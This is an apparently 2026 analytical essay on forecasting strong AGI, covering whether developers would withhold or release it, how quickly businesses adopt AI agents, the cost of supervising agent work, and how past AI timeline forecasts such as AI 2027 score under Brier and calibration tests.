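The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor who finds a problem might delay a release, but these commitments don't require anyone to withhold a model.

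Stricter rules are plausible. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and for a debate about whether to prohibit the most dangerous abilities. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Transformer judged after the midterm elections that strong American legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Mandatory testing would probably delay the release of strong AGI by weeks or months if the model passed, and could delay it for much longer if the model failed.

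### Technologies that people held back

Some technologies have stayed unused for decades although people knew roughly how to build them. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputed the claim that nobody can stop a valuable technology. Her examples included nuclear power, which many countries slowed down, and the cloning and genetic modification of people. She pointed out that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even without an explicit agreement and though it might make them more competitive.

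Human reproductive cloning is the example that looks most like a complete refusal. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person since. The United States has no federal law against it. Public opposition is probably much of the reason it hasn't happened. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* reports that polls have consistently shown overwhelming opposition to using cloning to create children, and that politicians of both parties have mostly agreed.

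Cloning was also unsafe, which makes the restraint less impressive. Dolly was the only successful birth in 277 attempts, and many animals cloned after her had defects (Beliefnet, 2002). The safety argument has since weakened. *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry* cites a 2020 study that produced healthy cloned macaques with no signs of abnormal development. The refusal to clone humans has continued so far, so it doesn't seem to depend only on the risk to the child.

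Human cloning is still a poor comparison for strong AGI. Few people want a cloned child, and a country that bans cloning loses almost nothing. But companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from AI, and many of their customers want agents. People also rejected cloning before anyone depended on it, whereas strong AGI would arrive as the next version of products that millions of people use every day, so there may be no obvious point at which to refuse it.

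Early genetic engineering is a closer match. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, researchers resumed most of the work under safety rules. OpenAI's pauses followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. When a technology is useful and its makers think they can contain the risk, restraint usually only delays it.

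### Five developers and one release

A single cautious developer can't keep strong AGI off the market if others have it too. Suppose five developers have built it, and each independently withholds it with probability 0.8. All five hold back only if every one of them makes the same choice, so

P(at least one releases) = 1 − 0.8⁵ = 1 − 0.328 ≈ 67%

The public will probably get strong AGI even if each developer has an 80% chance of withholding it. That chance would have to be about 98% for the probability of any release to fall to 10%.

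A binding common rule could achieve this by changing all five decisions at once. Suppose governments forbid release, and each developer that is subject to the rule breaks it with probability 0.02:

| Situation | Chance that at least one of the five releases |
|---|---|
| No rule, independent decisions | 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% |
| No rule, but all five always decide alike | 20% |
| The rule binds all five | 1 − 0.98⁵ = 10% |
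| The rule binds three, and two are outside its reach | 1 − 0.98³ × 0.8² = 40% |
| A 30% chance of a rule that binds all five | 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 67% = 50% |

A rule that covered only American companies would therefore lose much of its value if Chinese developers also had strong AGI. It would also need to cover open weights, because one developer publishing its model's weights would undo everyone else's restraint.

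The assumption of independence is wrong, but it is hard to tell by how much. A frightening accident would make all the developers more cautious at once, which lowers the chance that any of them releases. Competition has the opposite effect. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one release could quickly lead to several. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting that framework, and the new version may treat rivals differently.

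The number of developers also depends on the date. If one company reaches strong AGI well before the others, the chance of release is only 20% at first, and it rises as more companies catch up. The calculation assumes that the companies are already close to each other in capability.

### Putting numbers on release

A withholding probability of 0.8 is useful for illustration but too high for a forecast over several years. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) found in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, but not stopping them. Carbon's restricted stage lasted 13 days. Developers may be more careful with strong AGI, which would be much more capable than these models. Even so, the probability that a typical developer would keep strong AGI off the market for two years with no law requiring it is probably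 below 0.5.

A withholding probability of 0.5 for each of five developers over two years gives a 97% chance that at least one releases. If there is also a 15% chance of a binding rule that covers all of them, the overall chance is

0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 97% ≈ 84%

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the chance of a common rule. Raising that chance from 15% to 40% lowers the result to about 62%. Customers can easily build agents from a model they can call, so strong AGI is only slightly less likely to be available for use in agents than to be available at all.

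Internal agents are much more likely. No law forbids them, the benefits to research are immediate, and the developer can watch the agents closely and stop them. If strong AGI can work in an agent at all, there is perhaps a 95% chance that its developer will run it in one within a year of building it. The main exceptions would be a government taking control of the system, or an early failure so serious that the company only lets it answer questions. A pause like OpenAI's in September would hardly affect this estimate, because it would have to last most of the year to change the outcome.

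## Estimate how widely such agents would be used

Businesses may buy access to strong AGI the day it is released and still do most of their work as before. The spread of a technology through an economy, which economists call diffusion, usually takes much longer than a product launch.

Suppose an insurance company wants an agent to settle claims for water damage. The claims are in a thirty-year-old database that other programs can't easily reach. Customers' photographs and bank details are confidential, and the rules that experienced adjusters follow aren't all written down. The managers have no record of how the agent performs on their claims. Local law may require a licensed adjuster to approve each settlement, and if that adjuster has to study the whole file again, the agent saves little. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a survey of earlier studies of companies, lists much the same obstacles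 and adds that agents can respond differently to the same input. A more intelligent model removes some of these obstacles, but any legal requirement for a licensed adjuster's approval remains.

### The case for slow spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it to electricity. They divide the process into four stages: developers improve the models, companies build products from them, individuals learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models mainly speed up the early ones.

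In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. They also argue that most limits on AI are outside the AI system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. For example, air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone involved knows how much harm the delay in replacing it does.

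Their main precedent is the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the rest. Narayanan told O'Reilly that this brought little advantage until factories distributed power to small, specialized machines. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, but they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their staff, which is largely why productivity gains took decades. The IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam had also been slow, with gains coming only after 1830.

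The electrification of factories is good evidence that companies will have to reorganize before agents pay off. It is weaker evidence that they will need decades, because factory owners also had to wait for power stations to be built and for their old buildings to wear out.

### The case for fast spread

Software agents don't require businesses to build new infrastructure. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) points out that AI runs on computers and networks that businesses already have, and that people can use it by typing or speaking. It reports that 40% of American employees use AI at work, twice the share two years earlier, and estimates that the internet took about five years to spread as far as AI did in two. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says search engines, social media and smartphones are better comparisons, since all of them spread within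 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says coding assistants came into wide use among software developers one to four years after release.

Capable agents could also help deploy themselves. Sarma and colleagues describe the argument that very capable systems would adapt to each organization, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. For example, strong AGI could connect to the insurer's old database, work out the adjusters' unwritten rules from past claims and test itself on files whose outcomes are known.

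How much time this saves depends on what else the company is waiting for. Suppose the insurer's project needs 14 months of technical work, then 10 months for contracts, regulators and staff training. If agents finish the technical work in one month, the project takes 11 months instead of 24. Even faster agents couldn't reduce the total below 10 months.

New companies could avoid much of this delay because they have no old process to replace. An insurer founded after strong AGI could design its claims department around agents, much as manufacturers could design new factories around electric motors. So the fast case seems right for software and lightly regulated industries with many new companies, while the slow case fits hospitals and public agencies better because new competitors rarely replace them.

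### How people use agents today

Programmers have adopted agents faster than any other profession. In February 2026, Anthropic put Claude Code's annualized revenue at more than $2.5 billion. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

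These agents mostly work in short bursts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code runs before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as new users arrived. The best Claude model at the time had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, but that figure measures how long tasks take humans, so it isn't directly comparable to how long the agent runs. Still, the longest runs grew steadily between model releases, which suggests that users were giving the agents less freedom than they could handle.

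People give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had reached 750. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns rather than 5%, because they were moving from approving each step to watching for trouble.

Agents were used much less outside programming. Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. Nearly half of the actions involved software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because the model that classified the actions misclassified some as involving a person, but customers may also review the results later, which Anthropic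 can't observe. All these figures predate the models released since the spring, so agents probably run for longer now.

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent builders between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 described a system already in production or on trial. Of these deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. Builders named reliability as their biggest problem, and some teams had to keep old models running because a newer one broke their agent. Even so, 83% of the builders who had compared alternatives preferred the agent to ordinary software or human labor.

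The sample favors successful projects, so it can't show how often agent projects fail. Pan and colleagues had trouble finding working deployments, and cite other studies in which agents often failed or fell short of expectations. Users may not notice a disappointing result. In a METR experiment in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but their misjudgment is a reason to distrust companies' own reports of success.

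### What business surveys can show

Official surveys ask about AI in general, so they put only an upper limit on the use of agents. The US Census Bureau sends its survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. By early October 2026, 24.6% had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates a recent average of 40.7% for businesses with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with fewer than five. In November 2025, the Bureau changed its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, so a chart that joins the old and new figures shows a jump in use that did not happen.

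New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of using them grow at a constant rate. If the Census figures follow such a curve, half of American businesses will use AI of some kind around the end of 2028. If the figures follow a straight line, that will happen in late 2029.

Other sources report much higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September, but it uses payment data from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers may not be typical. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

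That shallow use matters more here than the disagreement over how many businesses use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of American businesses that had adopted AI by January 2026 used it in three or fewer functions. Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026) describes a Census survey of workers in which much of the AI use was help with everyday tasks and didn't seem to involve autonomous agents. Either 24.6% or 69% would be far too high an estimate of the share of businesses that run agents.

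### Did agents join the workforce in 2025?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies." One of these predictions proved more accurate than the other.

The first part of the prediction was broadly right, since agents did start doing paid work. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used agents to prepare insurance approvals for doctors, help sales staff with customer care and sort reports of software failures. Most of these agents worked under close supervision, so "join the workforce" somewhat overstates what happened.

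The second part was wrong for most companies. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports similar results from Census Bureau surveys conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, in which 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. If all their AI together made no noticeable difference, agents can't have made much. Some software companies were probably exceptions, and Altman did write "may". Even so, agents arrived roughly on schedule but had not yet had the predicted effect on ordinary companies, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected.

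### A cost test for replacing a person

Whether a company gains from an agent depends on the cost of checking its work as well as on how often it succeeds. Suppose each attempt at a task costs $40, checking the result costs $60, and half of the attempts pass. The company needs two attempts on average, so

expected cost per finished task = (40 + 60)/0.5 = $200

A person would charge $400, so the agent is half the price even though it fails half the time.

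Now suppose the check misses some errors, and each one costs the company $1,000 later. If *q* is the share of finished tasks with such an error, the agent loses its advantage when

200 + 1,000*q* = 400

which gives *q* = 20%. This treats the person as perfect. If the person's work also contained costly errors 5% of the time, the agent could have them up to 25% of the time and still be no more expensive.

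The result changes if the checker has to redo the work. Checking then costs $400, and a finished task costs (40 + 400)/0.5 = $880. Even an agent that never failed would cost $440, more than the person it would replace. A programmer can check code easily by running it, but Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, which could slow the growth of trust in agents in those fields.

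A company could also skip the check and accept whatever the agent produces. With half of the attempts wrong, that would cost 40 + (0.5 × 1,000) = $540 per task, so today the company should keep the checker. If the failure rate is *f* and the check catches every failure, skipping it becomes cheaper when

40 + 1,000*f* < 100/(1 − *f*)

which requires *f* to be below about 6.7%. The more an error costs, the lower this threshold is:

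| Cost of an uncaught error | Share of uncaught errors at which a checked agent costs as much as a person | Failure rate below which skipping the check is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20% | 6.7% |
| $10,000 | 2% | 0.6% |
| $100,000 | 0.2% | 0.06% |

An agent therefore has to be far more reliable to work alone than to work under supervision, and its owner has to know that it is that reliable. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.06%, a hospital would need to see about 5,000 cases in a row without a failure, and it might have to start the count again when the developer replaced the model.

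### Assistants in medicine, law and government

Strong AGI would match skilled professionals, but hospitals might still check its every decision, which they don't do for doctors. Doctors work unchecked partly because they can lose their licenses or be sued for malpractice. A flaw in a widely used model could also harm patients in a thousand hospitals before anyone noticed, whereas a doctor's mistakes affect one practice.

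People in medicine already use AI widely but delegate little to it. In the Census figures for early October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, more than the average for all businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but for some this meant transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing decisions over to AI. Anthropic's data fit this pattern. Agents that retrieved patients' records scored 3.2 out of 10 for autonomy, compared with 7.7 for agents that traded cryptocurrency, although some of those trades may have been simulated.

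In law, an agent could research a case and draft every document, but courts generally expect a licensed lawyer to sign the filing and answer for it. In government, statutes often give a particular official the power to refuse a benefit or issue a permit, and the person affected may have a right to reasons and an appeal. A legislature would have to change such rules before an agent could take over, however well it performed. Until then, strong AGI could do 95% of the work in these fields and still count as an assistant, because a person would have to approve the result.

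That approval may become a formality. An official who has 300 well-argued recommendations to sign each day won't study them all. Forecasting questions about these professions should therefore specify whether a person must review each decision or only approve it.

The chance that strong AGI will be widely used in agents depends on what counts as wide use. If it is on general sale, there is at least a 95% chance that software companies will run it in agents on a large scale within a year, since they already do this with weaker models. There is perhaps a 70% chance that, within three years, most American companies with at least 250 employees will use it for at least one process without approving each step. About two-fifths of these companies use AI of any kind today, so adoption would have to be much faster than in 2026. The chance that unsupervised agents will make most final decisions in medicine,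 law or government within five years is probably below 10%.

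## Combine the estimates and score the forecast

A forecast that strong AGI will be released in software agents by a certain date is the product of three probabilities:

P(released in agents) = P(strong AGI exists) × P(it runs as an agent, if it exists) × P(a developer releases it, if both are true)

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives strong AGI a 50% chance of existing by the chosen date, a 95% chance of running as an agent if it does, and a 90% chance of release after that. The result is

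0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 43%

Changing one input at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Change | Chance of release in agents by the date | Chance if strong AGI exists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 86% |
| Strong AGI has a 20% chance of existing | 17% | 86% |
| Strong AGI has an 80% chance of existing | 68% | 86% |
| It has an 80% chance of running as an agent | 36% | 72% |
| It has a 60% chance of release | 29% | 57% |

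The date of strong AGI has by far the largest effect on the middle column and none on the last one. People who ask whether human-level AI is *guaranteed* to end up in software agents are asking about the last column, and a guarantee would require the second and third factors to both equal 1. Even a looser standard of 99% would require each factor to be about 99.5%, and a binding ban on release is too plausible for that. If a developer's internal agents count, the chance rises to about 0.95 × 0.95 = 90%, which is still not a guarantee.

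The multiplication is valid only if each factor takes the earlier ones into account. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In a race, strong AGI has an 80% chance of existing by the date and a 95% chance of release. Under restraint, the figures are 20% and 50%. The overall chance that it exists is 50%, and it is tempting to average the two release figures and use 72.5%. But if strong AGI exists by the date, the future is probably a race, so the correct figure is

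(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5)/0.5 = 86%

With a 95% chance of running as an agent, the combined forecast is 41%, while the simple average would have given 34%.

The release factor also has to refer to the same date as the first factor, because a developer that finishes a system in the last month before that date may still be testing it when the date arrives. Anyone forecasting wide use needs a fourth factor. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* separately estimates the gap between AGI and its use at work, and attributes nearly all the chance of a gap longer than ten years to regulation.

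### Methods that share data

When several methods give the same year, we can be more confident in that year, but the increase should be smaller if the methods could all be wrong for the same reason.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive gave nearly the same answer "independently". The methods extrapolated time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and all three fed into the same AI Futures Model. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing. Kokotajlo became only slightly more confident, which seems about right.

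A standard formula shows what shared errors do to an average. If each of *n* methods is typically wrong by *σ* years and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, then

typical error of the average = *σ* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*)

Averaging five methods that are each typically wrong by four years reduces the typical error to 1.8 years if their errors are independent, but only to 3.5 years if their errors have a correlation of 0.7.

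Forecasts of AGI share a lot of data. The best-known extrapolation is based on METR's time horizons, the AI Futures Model uses them as an input, and most surveyed experts have probably seen them. METR's estimate for Anthropic relies on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which other forecasters extrapolate directly. Historical base rates share the least data with the other methods, but they are the weakest evidence. A useful check is to suppose that one source is wrong and see how many of the dates would change.

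### The Brier score

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probabilities for yes-or-no questions. For each question,

score = (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The 2025 AI Digest survey supplies a real example. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models during the year. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for model autonomy. All three happened, so the score is

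(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²)/3 = 0.26

This is slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone. A fourth question, about persuasion, never got an answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest, and so best, when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerating to sound bold or hedging to sound careful makes the expected score worse.

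We can't yet use scores to tell who is right about strong AGI. A forecast that it will arrive by 2040 can't be scored until then unless it arrives sooner, and a forecast of whether it would be released if it existed can't be scored until it exists. For now, people have to judge forecasters by their answers to questions that resolve sooner.

### How recent forecasters did

Epoch AI analyzed the AI Digest survey, in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

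| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
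| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results well, except on Cybench, but were much worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold.

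People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same on one-year benchmark forecasts as people who expected it later, so doing well on those forecasts doesn't show whose AGI date to trust. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Erdil disagree more about how much high benchmark scores mean than about how fast scores will rise.

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics around 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. AI did so in 2026, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86 on that question.

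Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one because he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel seems to have been even more cautious. When its survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as the long-run trend since 2019, although METR had already reported much faster growth in January. On May 8, 18 days after the survey opened, METR measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

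These results are good evidence that most forecasters relied too heavily on the older, slower trend, but they don't show that forecasters always underestimate AI. Most of the errors come from one period in which progress sped up, so they are more like one repeated mistake than many separate ones. Forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

A high rate of correct predictions can mislead too. Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. But predictions that a breakthrough won't happen within a year are usually right. Todd reports that Marcus also dismissed a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as "pure fantasy", though Schmidt was one of the few people to anticipate AI's progress in mathematics. A fair comparison would need both men's probabilities for the same questions.

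### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a possible path to superintelligence by the end of 2027, with dates and numbers that make it unusually easy to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, where 100% means on schedule. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and revised it to about 75% in July. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which quantities they included and how they averaged them.

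In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in February they gave later dates, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

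The single percentage hides large differences in accuracy between predictions. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but the best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in the authors' central calculation but only 66% of the pace in their published curve, which contained an error. The authors graded their own work, although they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

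Reaching 65–90% of the predicted pace is better than it sounds, because the authors didn't expect events to move quite that fast. Their most likely year was 2027, but their median dates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the forecast as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about an 80% chance of moving more slowly.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

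Kokotajlo and Lifland have published enough forecasts to show how they respond to evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, meaning TED-AI. The April 2026 figures were calculated by subtracting the change of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
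|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Some newspapers made the 2025 delay look larger by comparing the scenario's most likely year with later medians.

The forecasters had specific reasons for each change. During 2025 they corrected mistakes in their model, and Lifland took account of METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down. Greenblatt had thought a time horizon of eight hours was possible by August 2025, but progress that year included no very large jumps. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Opus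 4.6 had impressed him. That last change was a judgment, so it could more easily be an overreaction than a change based on a new measurement.

Changing direction isn't a fault in itself. Good forecasters can't predict which way they will next revise a probability, because if they could, they should revise it now. So a long run of changes in one direction is more suspicious than a reversal. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031, which suggests he had been reacting too slowly.

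The size of the changes gives another test. For a well-calibrated forecaster who starts at probability *p*, the squares of the later changes should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average by the time the answer is known. Starting from 20%, the expected total is 0.16. Someone who goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20% and then to 50% again has reached 3 × 0.3² = 0.27. This can happen by chance on one question, but a forecaster whose totals are repeatedly this far above the expected value is overreacting. Applying the test to the AI Futures Project would require its probabilities for one fixed date at every update, since medians aren't enough.

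Cotra may have overreacted when she revised her forecast for 2026, relying heavily on a single model. In January, her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at year-end was 24 hours. After Opus 4.6 did unexpectedly well, she guessed over 100 hours instead. METR's November figure of 27 hours is for different tasks, but it makes her first forecast look better than the revision.

The AI Futures Project's November revision also relies heavily on one source, METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks many people were correcting for not having believed what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying about their own progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

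Suppose someone gave TED-AI a 15% chance of arriving before 2028 and then read the report. To reach 35%, the low end of the group's range, they would have to think METR's findings were three times as likely if TED-AI will arrive before 2028 as if it won't. To reach 65%, the high end, they would have to think the findings were more than ten times as likely. A factor of three is easy to defend, but a factor of ten is hard to justify from a heavily redacted report on one company that, as Tadepalli points out, covers only AI research. The group was right to raise its estimates, but the upper end of its range looks like an overreaction.

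Lifland and colleagues' August model gave the current acceleration less than a 4% chance. If they are right about that acceleration, the model's Brier score on that question is at least 0.92. After an error that large, a forecaster should widen the range of dates as well as move it.

### A prediction nobody can grade

Every year the State of AI Report, a review of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, publishes predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous set. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents, and anyone will be able to check whether that happened. Another reads, in full, "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI, no probability and no stated way of deciding whether it came true.

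In the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) points out that in a year some people will say AGI has arrived, others will say it is far away, and nobody will be able to prove either side wrong. Lee contrasts this with the report's failed prediction that a large retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents. Agents did buy things, but far less than predicted, and the 5% threshold made it clear that the prediction had failed.

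The report is still unusually open about its record. Since 2018 it has graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But the predictions have no probabilities attached, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, and how good a 48% hit rate is depends on how bold the predictions were.

Forecasters can make a vague prediction testable by restating it as criteria that events could meet or fail. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* did this with Anthropic's prediction, then gave it about a 6% chance. Similarly, "AGI 2027" could become "By December 31, 2027, most members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel will agree that a system meets the panel's definition of AGI." A forecast that also covers agents needs two more questions, whether the developer runs the system in agents internally and whether outside customers can.

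### What should change an estimate

An observation should change a forecast only as far as it is surprising. Another difficult proof in mathematics, for example, should now have little effect. If one result would raise an estimate, its absence should lower the estimate at least slightly. These observations would be informative over the next year or two:

- METR's staff start using evaluations that AI designed. In November they found none of them useful, so this would be progress on work that is hard to score. It should move the date of strong AGI earlier, by more than a similar gain in coding would.
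- Time horizons on a fixed set of tasks double in clearly less than 3.6 months, several times in a row. This should move the date earlier, while a return to seven months should move it later.
- After a month of working for customers, an agent fails only half as often on unfamiliar tasks, although its model hasn't changed. The State of AI Report predicts this for 2027. It would weaken the objection that AI can't learn on the job, so it should move the date earlier.
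- An AI team that sets its own agenda beats human-led research with equal time and computing power. This should move the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher much earlier, and the date of strong AGI less.
- Leading developers stop increasing their spending on computing for a year. This should move the date later, mainly by lowering the chances for 2028 and afterwards.
- The United States and China agree to block the release of models above some level of ability, including open weights. This should sharply lower the chance of release. It should change the date of strong AGI only if the agreement also limits training.
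- A leading developer offers its best model for a year only as a chat service, with automated use blocked. This should lower the chance of release in agents, but hardly affect the chance of internal agents.
- Card companies, insurers or courts settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. This should raise estimates of how widely people will use agents, and leave the date of strong AGI unchanged.
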